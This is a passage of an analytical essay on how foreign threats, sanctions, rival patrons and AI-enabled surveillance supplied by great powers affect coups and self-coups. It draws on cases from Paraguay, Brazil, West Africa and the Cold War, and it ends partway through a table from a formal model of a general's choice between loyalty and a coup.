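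The American embassy published its statement early that evening, before Wasmosy or the opposition parties had said anything in public. The Brazilian and Argentine embassies followed. The three ambassadors then went to Oviedo's base, but he refused to see them. That night Wasmosy thought seriously about resigning to prevent bloodshed, which would have given Oviedo much of what he wanted without a fight. Service, the American ambassador, took Wasmosy to the embassy compound, where calls from Washington and other capitals urged him to stay in office. By 3 a.m. he had all but ruled out resigning.

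Oviedo received a more direct threat the next day. General Zenildo Lucena, a Brazilian officer who had once been his instructor, telephoned to tell him that Brazil's president, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, would impose severe economic and political sanctions if there was a coup. Oviedo gave up his command on April 24 in return for a promise to make him defense minister. Most of the ambassadors disliked the bargain but treated it as a domestic matter. Crowds in the capital protested against it, and on April 25 Wasmosy withdrew the offer.

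Stromberg (1997) interviewed sixteen Paraguayan politicians, academics, movement leaders and journalists for *Did Regional Integration Save Democracy in Paraguay?* He concludes that outsiders played the main part at first, and that the protesters, who never numbered more than 10,000, became important only once foreign support was clear. The sanctions threat may have mattered less than he suggests. The navy, air force and police had declared support for President Wasmosy early on April 23, and one interviewee who took part in the crisis thought the immediate danger had more or less passed that day. The prompt public statements may have mattered more, because they showed undecided officers that Wasmosy had foreign support, and the overnight calls kept him in office long enough for those officers to side with him.

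Paraguay was also unusually exposed to foreign pressure because Brazil and Argentina were its main neighbors and trading partners, and all three belonged to Mercosur, a South American trade bloc founded in 1991. The other members worried that a successful coup would encourage their own officers to attempt one. In 1998, two years after the crisis, Mercosur's members adopted a treaty rule on suspending undemocratic members.

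### Brazil in 2022

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Court documents suggest that Bolsonaro personally edited a decree to overturn the result and imprison a Supreme Court judge. The Supreme Court convicted him in 2025 of attempting a coup (Bateman and Stuenkel, 2025, *Did the Bolsonaro Trial Really Save Brazil's Democracy?*). Because he was still in office, what he planned was a self-coup, and he needed the armed forces to carry it out.

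The American warnings began in 2021. *How U.S. Pressure Helped Save Brazil's Democracy* (Stuenkel 2024) describes a campaign by the White House, State Department, CIA, Senate and Pentagon. Its main public emissary to the generals was the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Brazilian officials who visited Washington in 2022 kept hearing that a break with democracy would isolate Brazil and reduce military cooperation with the United States, which Brazilian officers value highly. President Biden and many allies congratulated Lula within hours of the vote.

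These warnings came well before the officers had to choose a side, and they threatened something that mattered to the officers themselves. They were also believable, partly because the United States had little to gain from Lula, who had often antagonized it, while Bolsonaro had campaigned as pro-American. Still, the officers had strong reasons to go along with Bolsonaro. He had given more than 6,000 of them posts in government and state companies, and many would lose those posts under Lula.

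Three days after the runoff, Vice President Hamilton Mourão, a retired general, wrote that a coup "would put the country in a difficult situation internationally." A Brazilian diplomat and a military expert told Stuenkel that foreign pressure had been critical. Stuenkel thinks it was probably decisive but could not have worked without the broad domestic movement to defend the election. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to support Bolsonaro's plans, and they might have done so without any foreign warning. Marin (2023), in *The not-so-discreet US campaign to pressure Brazil's foreign policy*, is suspicious of the motive behind press reports of the campaign, arguing that they served American interests in Lula's foreign policy.

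American policy toward Bolsonaro changed with the president, so a plotter who can wait for a friendlier government in Washington has less reason to fear the current one. In 2025 Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Brazil to press it to drop the case against Bolsonaro. Welch (2025) observes in *Thanks to Trump*, a hostile commentary, that the prosecution went ahead and Lula's popularity rose. The tariffs were public and affected the whole country, whereas the 2022 warnings were mostly private and addressed the few people whose consent Bolsonaro needed. In July 2026, before another presidential election, Brazil refused visas to two American officials and accused Washington of trying to influence the vote (Vaid 2026, *Brazil denies entry to Trump officials ahead of elections*).

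### Niger in 2023 and Benin in 2025

On July 26, 2023, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The army command backed Tchiani the next day, saying it wanted to avoid fighting between units. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) did not issue an ultimatum until July 30, after the officers had committed to the coup and while they held Bazoum hostage. It gave the new rulers a week to restore him or face possible force.

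They also had good reasons to doubt the threat. ECOWAS had not used force after the recent coups in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, but its Senate opposed an invasion, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat one as an attack on themselves. The deadline passed and no troops came. ECOWAS did close borders and freeze assets, and Nigeria cut off electricity. This hurt ordinary Nigeriens badly but did not make Tchiani give up power, and ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025, which took away much of its remaining influence over them.

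Soldiers in Benin announced on December 7, 2025, that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Within hours, at Talon's request, Nigerian President Bola Tinubu sent his air force to drive the plotters out of the state broadcaster and a military camp, according to Premium Times' *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025). France helped with intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* credits the air support with keeping the plotters from taking the main airport. Loyal troops regained control that day, and ECOWAS announced a force from Ghana, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

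Talon was free to ask for help and part of his army was still fighting for him, whereas Bazoum was a prisoner and his army had changed sides. Intervening in Benin therefore meant helping a government that could win, while intervening in Niger would have meant a war. Besides principle, Nigeria had practical reasons to act. Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, mentions trade, cooperation against jihadist groups and Tinubu's wish to recover the standing he had lost over Niger. Tinubu also had a personal reason, since the Nigerian authorities had broken up a military plot against him, as Hessoun (2026) recalls in *Face à la contagion des coups d'État ouest-africains*.

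Deterrence failed to stop the soldiers in Benin from attacking, but foreign help then lowered their chance of success while the outcome was still open. Obasi thinks the intervention also warned other plotters in the region. They have now seen that ECOWAS can act quickly, but also that it did not reverse the coups in five other member states after 2020.

### When pressure on the ruler encourages plotters

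Foreign threats can encourage a coup when they are aimed at a ruler's policy rather than at the plotters. In the summer of 1938 Hitler was preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, and several senior German officers expected a disastrous war with Britain and France. Colonel Hans Oster of military intelligence and General Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district, planned to arrest Hitler once he ordered the attack. General Franz Halder, the new chief of the army general staff, was to give the signal.

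The plotters wanted Britain to threaten war openly. They thought other officers would then see that Hitler was leading Germany to defeat, and the public might accept a coup as a rescue. Their emissary Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin took this message to London in August, and a diplomat at the German embassy repeated it to the foreign secretary in September. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain discounted it and compared Kleist to the Jacobites, exiles who had once sought French help against an English king.

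On September 28, with the British fleet mobilizing, Witzleben was waiting for orders. That afternoon Hitler agreed to a conference at Munich, where Britain and France let him take the Czechoslovak border region without fighting. The plotters had lost their justification, and Halder called off the coup. Historians dispute whether it would have worked. Much of the evidence is postwar testimony from participants who had reason to exaggerate their resolve. Halder had hesitated throughout, and the army's commander in chief had not committed himself.

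Foreign threats make inaction less attractive to officers, because they expect to share in the country's defeat or isolation. The threats can also persuade officers that their colleagues have drawn the same conclusion. *Supporter of stability or agent of agitation?* (Thyne 2010) compared American foreign policy signals with coups in Latin America between 1960 and 1999 and found a similar pattern. Hostile signals toward a government made a coup more likely, and supportive signals made one less likely. The effect was stronger when the country depended more on the American economy and when the signals specifically mentioned the military.

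The result might partly reflect Washington turning against governments that were already visibly losing their hold on power. But that would not easily explain why mentioning the military matters. The study also complicates the use of general hostility to deter seizures, because a rival that denounces a reckless president may give generals a reason to remove him, even though the rival would prefer to avoid a coup in a nuclear-armed state.

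### After a seizure succeeds

If deterrence fails, a government that threatened sanctions must decide whether to impose them. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, compared how foreign states and international organizations responded to coups with how democratic the resulting governments became. Coup leaders supported by democracies tended to move toward elections, which helped them keep that support, while those who were condemned tended to become more authoritarian to survive.

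The association between condemnation and worse regimes does not establish that condemnation makes regimes worse, because democracies are probably quickest to condemn the most brutal coups and find it easiest to support officers who have already promised elections. Egypt also did not fit the pattern in 2013. President Obama avoided calling the army's removal of Mohamed Morsi a coup and continued American aid, yet Egypt did not return to democracy.

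If punishment pushes a regime toward repression, foreign governments have a good reason to drop their threats once the plotters have won, and plotters can foresee this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, recommends isolating coup leaders while a reversal is still possible, but negotiating with them and preparing concessions once they have consolidated power. That may be the most sensible policy case by case, but it rewards plotters who consolidate quickly. An AI-enabled seizure could be over in hours, leaving almost no time when the guide would recommend isolation.

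Coup leaders can also make themselves useful to foreign governments by supplying peacekeepers. In *Staying Compliant or Staying in Office?*, Flinchum (2022) found that coup governments tend to contribute more troops to peacekeeping missions, and that those that drew foreign criticism contributed more than other coup governments. Foreign governments that need those troops may then find it harder to keep up the pressure.

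Foreign pressure after a coup can change what the plotters gain. *Electoral Reversals*, which uses data on more than 200 coups since 1960, argues that foreign forces may be too slow to stop a rapid seizure, but that donors have plenty of time to push the new rulers toward elections. Officers may still attempt a coup, because they can change policy before the elections. For a faction that wants permanent control, a credible prospect of forced elections would remove most of the gain.

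### Treaty clauses and missing coups

Regional organizations have tried to make punishment more predictable by writing it into treaties. A democracy clause requires every member state to be a democracy and lets the others suspend any that stops being one. Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, studied eight organizations with such clauses. Between 1991 and 2008, states subject to a clause were less likely to experience coup attempts, and the attempts that occurred were less likely to succeed. However, the evidence varied widely between cases, and Wobig describes the clauses as promising but unproven.

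Members enforced these clauses more consistently than one might expect. From 2000 onward, they suspended or condemned every state subject to a clause that had a successful coup, and withheld suspension only after the new rulers promised early elections. But enforcement did not always reverse the coup. In June 2009, soldiers in Honduras seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended Honduras, no country recognized the new government, and sanctions may have cost up to $2 billion. The interim president, Roberto Micheletti, held out until the November elections, and most governments recognized the winner over the next two years.

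Micheletti insisted that Congress had lawfully accepted Zelaya's resignation, on the basis of a letter dated three days before the coup. Wobig concluded from case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand that coup leaders take treaties into account when they choose their allies and their public justification. Treaty clauses may therefore encourage plotters to disguise a seizure as well as deter them from attempting one.

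It is difficult to estimate how many coups a threat prevented because a deterred plot usually leaves no public trace. Powell and Thyne's count of open attempts would miss a plot abandoned after a private warning. Threats can even look harmful when they work. Suppose foreign governments issue warnings in 20 countries, where ten coups would otherwise take place, and the warnings prevent six of them. Coups still occur in four of the 20 countries, or 20 percent. If the figure elsewhere is 2 percent, a simple comparison would suggest that warnings make coups ten times as likely.

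Comparing coup rates in states with and without democracy clauses can make the clauses look more effective than they are. Stable democracies can easily promise to remain democratic, and some organizations admit only states that already meet the standard. European members lower the average coup rate among states with clauses, although coups in Europe were rare anyway. But some fragile governments sign because they fear their own armies, which would make the clauses look less effective than they are. Researchers can adjust for income, past coups and similar differences, but not for everything that leads a government to sign.

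The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014* attributed a long decline in African coups to regional organizations that had adopted and enforced clear penalties, and suggested they may have deterred many more. Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in several countries subject to those penalties. Plotters may have stopped believing in the penalties once the first new juntas survived, or the earlier decline may have owed more to economic growth and the end of the Cold War. If the first explanation is right, penalties can quickly lose their deterrent effect after a few failures.

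### Why self-coups draw less punishment

A sitting ruler who dismantles the constitution already has the country's embassies, bank accounts and seat in international organizations. Foreign governments don't have to choose whom to deal with, as they do after an ordinary coup, and relations continue as before unless they act.

Laws against coups often do not apply to rulers who seize more power while in office. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American statute stops direct aid to a government after a military coup or decree overthrows the country's leader. The statute therefore does not cover a president who stays in office and closes the legislature. When Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in July 2021, the United States avoided calling it a coup, and two years later the European Union signed an agreement with him that included money to control migration.

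The presidents who enforce regional rules also have an interest in protecting rulers, because most of them fear their generals more than they fear each other. Cottiero and Haggard (2022) note in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* that autocrats dominate many regional bodies and use them to strengthen their rule against democratic challengers. Since 2007 the African Union's charter on democracy has prohibited constitutional changes that prevent a democratic change of government, but the union has responded to them far less firmly than to military coups.

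Many self-coups also give foreign governments no clear moment to respond. A ruler may fill the courts with supporters, postpone an election and extend emergency powers over several years, with a legal argument for each step. If foreign governments object to one step, the ruler can usually offer a concession on it. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, by contrast, broke openly with the constitution in April 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's support. The United States suspended most aid and the Organization of American States objected, but the pressure eased after he promised elections for a new assembly, and he remained in power until 2000.

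Foreign pressure has worked better when a ruler depended on people who could still refuse to cooperate. Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court in May 1993. The United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges, business leaders turned against him, and the army abandoned him within a week. In The Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh, whose rule had grown increasingly erratic over two decades (Ginsburg, *Democracies and International Law*), accepted that he had lost the December 2016 election, then changed his mind. ECOWAS recognized the winner and sent troops across the border in January 2017, and Jammeh went into exile. The lost election gave foreign governments a definite date and another president to support, neither of which a gradual self-coup would provide.

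These differences favor a president in an AI-enabled seizure, because he could defend replacing civil servants with loyal AI as ordinary administration. Foreign warnings to generals would also be less effective if those generals no longer controlled enough of the armed forces to stop him.

### Stronger states and dependent partners

Nearly every apparent success involved a stronger state acting on a weaker one that depended on it. Paraguay needed access to the Brazilian market. Benin is a small neighbor of Nigeria, and Senegal almost surrounds The Gambia. Brazil in 2022 was much larger, but its armed forces valued American cooperation enough to fear losing it. Thyne likewise found that American signals mattered more as economic dependence grew.

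The enforcer was also usually a partner of the target country. Partners can deliver private warnings through military contacts, and they can withdraw benefits. They also have reasons to want a stable neighbor, whereas a rival may gain from instability. *Do Democracy Clauses Matter?* (2015) observes that political instability in one member of a trade bloc can damage the others, which gives all of them a stake in preventing it.

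A rival's threats can also fail because deterrence requires that people who hold back escape the punishment. If a country already faces export controls, tariffs and hostile military planning, its officers may expect these to continue whether or not they join a coup. Between great powers, much of the economic punishment may already be in place, and reversing a seizure by force could mean nuclear war. The plotters could also accuse anyone who repeated the rival's warning of being a foreign agent, an accusation the Bolsheviks' opponents made against them in 1917.

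The enforcer's rivals can also weaken its threats. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that American methods from past decades no longer produce the same results, because new rulers can turn to China or Russia for money and security. WOLA, a research and advocacy group, reported that Xi Jinping publicly supported Brazil's sovereignty when the country came under American pressure in July 2026.

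Britain and Germany were real rivals in 1938, but the German plotters wanted a British threat to help them seize power. The failed seizures in Moscow in 1991 and 1993 took place in a great power, but foreign governments could do little beyond announcing whom they supported. No rival in these cases deterred a seizure of power in a great power by threatening to punish or reverse it.

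## How great powers in competition protect the rulers they depend on

A patron that punishes its client's new rulers may drive them to a rival. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both faced this risk whenever someone seized power in a country they supplied. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no other state offered comparable support for roughly two decades. Comparing coups before and after 1991 therefore gives some idea of what difference a second patron makes, although much else changed too.

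### How a rival patron weakens a threat

A patron may threaten to cut off aid if officers overthrow a client government. If they do it anyway, carrying out the threat might discourage other plotters, but it might also lead the new rulers to end the alliance. Competition between great powers makes this more likely, because the new rulers can turn to the patron's rival. It also makes losing the client worse for the patron, because the rival may get the military bases the patron loses. Officers can foresee that the patron will be more reluctant to cut off aid, so the threat deters them less.

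A patron that withdraws support as it threatened may still achieve little if a rival replaces that support. In the earlier example, sanctions that cut the plotter's gain from 10 to 5 deterred a plotter with a 0.85 chance of success. That plotter acts whenever the gain is above about 7.1, so a rival can undo the deterrent effect by restoring slightly more than two fifths of the loss.

Field Marshal Phibun Songkhram, who had allied Thailand with Japan in the Second World War, returned to power after a coup in November 1947. The political scientist Adam Casey recalls in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024) that Washington disliked the coup and had no interest in supporting Phibun, even though he presented himself as an anticommunist. After the communists won China's civil war in 1949 and North Korea invaded the South in 1950,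 the United States decided that it needed Phibun and began to arm his government.

The United States did not accept every coup. In 1962 President Kennedy supported one in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. When his brother Edward asked him why, Kennedy joked that he could see the difference only after thinking about it, according to *Electoral Reversals*. Officers elsewhere could hardly have predicted which coups he would punish.

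### Coups and elections before and after 1991

The main statistical comparison, *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2013), found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. *Electoral Reversals*, their 2011 draft, covers 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004 and records whether a competitive election followed within five years. It counts an election as competitive if opposition parties could run and the leader's own office was at stake. Its figures may differ slightly from the published ones.

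Elections followed 25 percent of the 167 coups from 1960 to 1990, and 74 percent of the 43 coups from 1991 to 2004. (This comparison includes at most one coup per country per year.) Coups also fell from about 5.4 a year to 3.1. The coup leader was out of power after 76 percent of the later elections, and foreign observers judged 82 percent of those they monitored to be free and fair.

Western aid seems to explain part of the change. Before 1991, countries that relied heavily on it held elections no sooner after a coup than other countries did, but from 1991 to 2001 they held them sooner. In that later period, the estimated chance of an election in a given year was 0.12 at very low dependence on aid and 0.30 at very high dependence. The very low level appears to be a negative amount of aid, which is impossible, so the realistic difference is probably somewhat smaller. Western aid stayed about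 the same, on average, after coups before 1991, but it fell by 20 percent after later coups, and governments that held elections had a much better chance of getting it back.

Goemans (2014) argues in *A coup for democracy?* that once Soviet aid had disappeared, coup leaders who refused to hold elections could find no other donor to pay their troops. The prospect of elections would have deterred mainly plotters whose policies were less popular than the ruler's.

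Niger was one of the countries most dependent on Western aid. In 1999, foreign aid covered about 80 percent of the government's operating budget. That April the presidential guard killed President Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, and its commander, Daouda Malam Wanké, took over. Wanké quickly promised the European Union that he would hold elections and asked it for money, and he handed over power that December. General Salou Djibo, who led a coup in 2010, also gave way to an elected president, though he first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. But an election could also keep a coup leader in power. Maïnassara had seized power in January 1996, and that July he dismissed the electoral commission during the voting and became president.

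Economic growth is unlikely to explain the decline in coups. In *Putsch for Democracy*, Goemans and Marinov (2008) count 42 countries whose leaders had come to power through a coup in 1976 and 21 in 2004, but average income outside the West was almost the same in 1995 as in 1975. The decline began in the 1980s, before the Soviet collapse. Elections did not always bring democracy. Even after 1990, about half of all coups against dictators installed another dictatorship.

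The harder problem is that coup leaders lost an alternative to the West at the same time as Western governments began to care more about elections. Donors with no rival and no interest in democracy might have ignored coups. A patron can also need a client for reasons unrelated to competition with another great power. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan after General Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999, then waived them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it wanted his help in Afghanistan. That is one reason Marinov and Goemans ended their main analysis in 2001.

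### Why Soviet clients suffered fewer coups

Competition also gave patrons a reason to prevent coups against rulers they already supported, and Moscow was much better at this than Washington. In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) studied every autocracy that had a great-power patron between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship lowered the risk that a regime would collapse, but American, French and British sponsorship made no detectable difference, despite the billions those countries spent. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Casey adds that soldiers never overthrew a Soviet-backed regime, whereas coups against American clients were common.

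Casey attributes the difference to the kind of army each patron built. American advisers tried to create professional forces that stayed out of politics, like their own. In a fragile dictatorship, such an army became the one organization strong enough to remove the ruler. Soviet advisers brought their own system of control, in which party officials and security agents inside the army watched its officers. This system was a form of coup-proofing, which means making a coup harder to carry out.

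In South Vietnam, President Ngô Đình Diệm had to coup-proof his army over the objections of his patron, the United States. He gave commands to political allies, set up overlapping intelligence agencies, and built a separate paramilitary force. American advisers wanted an army that could fight the communists, and complained that he was wasting their aid. In November 1960, American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him. He telephoned the American embassy but did not get the clear support he expected. His paramilitary force held out until loyal troops arrived. Diệm responded with more purges, which angered more officers. Three years later the United States backed the coup in which he was killed, and about half a dozen changes of government followed.

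The Soviet method protected rulers from their own armies but did not make those armies good at fighting. Officers tried and failed to overthrow Soviet-backed rulers in Ethiopia in 1989 and in Afghanistan in 1990, but rebels defeated both governments by 1992, after Soviet support had declined. The comparison between patrons is imperfect because many Soviet clients had come to power through revolutions, with armies that the ruling party had created, and Soviet troops were stationed in much of Eastern Europe. The results also depend on who counts as a client. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana accepted Soviet aid and security advisers, yet his own soldiers removed him in 1966.

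A ruler safe from coups can also more easily seize power unlawfully from within. Purging the army is normally dangerous, because officers who expect to lose their posts may strike first. In *Coup-Proofing in the Shadow of Intervention* (2019), Andrew Boutton argues that a foreign alliance reduces this danger. A ruler who expects an ally to step in can purge and exclude rivals more aggressively, and violence may follow. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. The effect depends on what the ruler believes, and that belief can be wrong, as Diệm's telephone call in 1960 showed. IFES's *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, which cites Boutton, recommends that democracies make clear whether they have kept their promises to cut security aid to rights abusers.

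Great-power competition therefore made Western patrons more willing to accept a successful coup by anticommunist officers. It also led Moscow to protect its clients from coups, which helped rulers stay in office after they had removed the legal limits on their power.

### Shifts of power among the leading states

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky gives more weight to sudden shifts in power among the great powers than to competition itself. In *Aftershocks* (2017), he argues that these shifts set off waves of regime change around the world. Democracy spread after the First World War. Fascism gained ground in the 1930s, after the Great Depression had discredited the democracies and while Germany was recovering quickly. Communism and democracy both spread after 1945, and democracy spread again after the Soviet collapse.

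Gunitsky argues that a rising power can impose its kind of government by force, or use trade and aid to reward governments that resemble its own. Other countries may also copy its kind of government simply because the rising power seems to be succeeding. The aid figures fit the use of rewards after 1991. But if copying also mattered, some coup leaders would have held elections even without pressure from donors, and comparing the two periods would exaggerate the effect of losing a rival patron. Gunitsky also expects these waves of regime change to recede as the leading power loses interest and its imitators run into trouble at home.

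Four shocks are too few for a strong test, and each coincided with many other changes. Gunitsky's account is useful mainly because it leads to a different prediction. If only the number of patrons matters, coup leaders should have an easier time whenever two great powers compete for clients. On Gunitsky's account, it also matters which power appears to be winning, so a country that gained a large lead through AI might see others copy its form of government, whether democratic or dictatorial.

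### The coups since 2020

Soldiers took power in Mali, Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. Russia became the main military partner of the new governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, while French troops left all three. Russia also protected Mali's rulers at the United Nations. In January 2022 Russia and China blocked a Security Council statement supporting regional sanctions on Mali, and in August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's own sanctions. This resembles the Cold War pattern, in which a second patron replaces the support a ruler has lost from the first.

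The timing suggests that Russian support did more to keep the new rulers in power than to cause the coups. Fighters from the Russian company Wagner arrived in Mali in December 2021, sixteen months after the first coup there. Russian troops reached Burkina Faso and Niger in 2024, well after soldiers had taken over. But officers in those two countries had been able to watch Mali's rulers replace France with Russia and stay in power.

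Coup leaders without Russian troops also kept power. In Chad, Mahamat Déby took over unconstitutionally in April 2021 when his father, the president, died of wounds from a battle with rebels. France supported him because it relied on Chad's army to fight jihadist groups. He won an election in 2024, and the coup leaders in Gabon and Guinea won theirs in 2025. All three elections came within five years of the coup, so by Marinov and Goemans's measure these coups might look like those of the 1990s. But the coup leader stayed in office each time, which happened after only about a quarter of the earlier elections.

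The governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger gave their leaders five more years in power without an election. But in 1999, when Niger had no alternative to Western aid, the coup leader Daouda Malam Wanké left power within months.

Domestic conditions explain much of why the coups happened. Jihadist groups were killing soldiers in large numbers in Mali and Burkina Faso, and officers blamed civilian leaders for it. Gabon had neither problem, but one family had ruled it for more than fifty years. Western interest in promoting democracy has also weakened. In July 2025 the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of most foreign elections. The instruction came too late to have caused the coups, but future plotters may take it into account.

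The evidence suggests that the earlier pattern has partly returned. Rulers can again turn to a second patron, but Russia offers far less than the Soviet Union did. It had only about 2,000 troops in Mali. In December 2024 it could not save Bashar al-Assad of Syria, a much longer-standing client, from a rebel advance, and gave him asylum instead.

### AI as something patrons supply

Patrons can now supply some of the surveillance that Soviet advisers once had to organize by hand. Facial recognition is an early example. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more of it after protests, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Their *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) counted 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies between 2008 and 2021, compared with 128 by American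 ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, a pattern that did not appear in American exports. Such purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the buyer's democratic institutions.

These results show who bought the technology and when, but not whether it kept anyone in power. A government that is becoming more repressive might buy cameras and rig elections for the same reason. The data also concern protests, whereas most coups come from the army. Cameras on city streets would reveal little about officers plotting inside their barracks. Current AI models could reveal more, because they can read and compare the messages of an entire officer corps, which would once have taken a large staff of informers.

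Later reporting shows a wider trade, with suppliers on both sides. In September 2025 Amnesty International reported that Pakistan monitors the internet with equipment from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, which replaced a system from the Canadian company Sandvine. Leaked documents showed that Geedge had also sold to Ethiopia, to Kazakhstan and to Myanmar, where soldiers had seized power in 2021. These systems inspect and filter internet traffic, and only some of their functions use AI.

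American policy on AI exports has moved from limiting sales toward promoting them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, and in July it ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad, partly so that other countries would not come to depend on Chinese AI. In November it allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. The conditions dealt mainly with keeping the chips out of Chinese hands, and much less with how the two monarchies might use AI on their own people. In January 2026 Qatar and the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains.

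China competes mainly with cheap equipment and models that anyone can download. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and promised to share AI with developing countries. A ruler who dislikes one supplier's conditions can therefore approach the other, as Cold War clients did. This gives both suppliers a reason to overlook domestic repression.

### A supplier's hold over a client ruler

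Besides better surveillance, a supplier could offer AI systems to guard the palace, run the army's communications and control its drones, which would leave a ruler with less to fear from disloyal officers. But if those systems ran on the supplier's computers or needed its updates, the supplier could switch them off, as a sponsor could with a faction's AI.

In a similar move, the United States told Diệm in October 1963 that it would stop funding his special forces, who protected him from coups, unless he placed them under the regular military command. The generals plotting against him took this as a sign of American approval. They had already asked for assurances that Washington would not try to stop them, and they attacked on November 1.

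AI could make such assurances even more valuable to plotters. Suppose a loyal AI system cuts their chance of success from 0.85 to 0.30, and they need at least 0.80 to act. They will go ahead only if they think the supplier is at least 91 percent likely to switch the system off. If they have as much to gain as to lose, they need only a 0.50 chance of success, so a 37 percent likelihood that the supplier will switch it off is enough. In either case, domestic plotters would have a strong reason to approach the supplier before approaching their fellow officers.

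Suppliers have already used this kind of power on a small scale. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved its data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The power to cut off service is therefore weaker when another supplier can take over, though a ruler facing a coup would have no time to change suppliers.

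Physical chips are harder to switch off than a cloud service. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible remote shutdown features in a chip it sold in China, and the company replied that its chips have no kill switches. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which would help detect smuggling but would not by itself let anyone disable the chips. A client could also avoid being cut off from a cloud service by running downloaded models on its own machines, though those models might have hidden loyalties.

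Competition makes it risky for a supplier to use the switch to enforce the law. If it shut down a ruler's systems because he had canceled an election, he might survive and turn to the rival supplier. Helping friendly plotters is safer, since they would probably keep buying from it once they were in power. A ruler who understood this might worry more about losing the supplier's favor than about breaking the constitution.

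## How a foreign threat changes the behaviour of soldiers and the powers of leaders

A foreign rival can affect a seizure of power without backing, threatening or supplying anyone inside the country. Fear of an attack from abroad may make soldiers less willing to risk a coup and the public more willing to let a leader govern without limits. Scholars have long disagreed about whether danger from abroad protects constitutional government or undermines it, partly because some study military coups and others study the powers of presidents.

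### Opposing views of danger from abroad

The political scientist Michael Desch argued in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) that a serious foreign threat makes an army easier for civilians to control. The threat gives soldiers a task outside the country and unites quarreling politicians, so officers cannot exploit their divisions. Control is weakest when the main danger is at home and the army's job is to police its own society. The Soviet Union fits this account. Its officers obeyed the party through four decades of the Cold War, and some joined a coup attempt in August 1991, after the Western threat had receded. But the plotters also wanted to stop the country from breaking up, which could explain the timing just as well.

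In 1941, Harold Lasswell expected governments to organize whole populations for war, because bombers had put them within an enemy's range. In this "garrison state", specialists in violence would become the most powerful group, and elections and legislatures would survive only as ceremonies. Aaron Friedberg argued in 2000 that the United States had faced the Soviet Union for decades without becoming such a state, because Americans' distrust of central government had limited taxes and planning. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned the mills.

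Douglas Gibler makes a narrower claim than Lasswell. He argues that danger concentrates power when a neighbour might occupy part of the homeland, and that disputes over other matters have much less effect.

### A general who has to win twice

A ruler who fears a foreign enemy needs a strong army, but a strong army can also overthrow the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, modelled this problem mathematically and pointed out that a general who seizes power must then survive the same foreign threat. Most earlier writers had overlooked this when they concluded that a greater foreign threat means a greater risk of a coup.

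In the model, the ruler first decides how strong an army to give the general. The general then attempts a coup or stays loyal, and finally whoever is in charge faces the enemy. Let s be the strength of the army, T the strength of the enemy, and 1 the strength of the ruler's own guards. The general defeats the guards with probability s/(s + 1) and the enemy with probability s/(s + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and losing either fight is worth nothing. A coup also costs him c whether or not it succeeds. Loyalty is then worth b × s/(s + T), while a coup is worth s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c. He stays loyal when

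T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

A stronger enemy makes both a coup and loyalty less attractive to the general, but it affects the coup more, because staging one loses him c in full however briefly he may hold power. With the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs (b = 0.25 and c = 0.30) and an army of strength 4, the general turns on the ruler if the enemy is weak and stays loyal if it is strong.

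| Enemy's strength (T) | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
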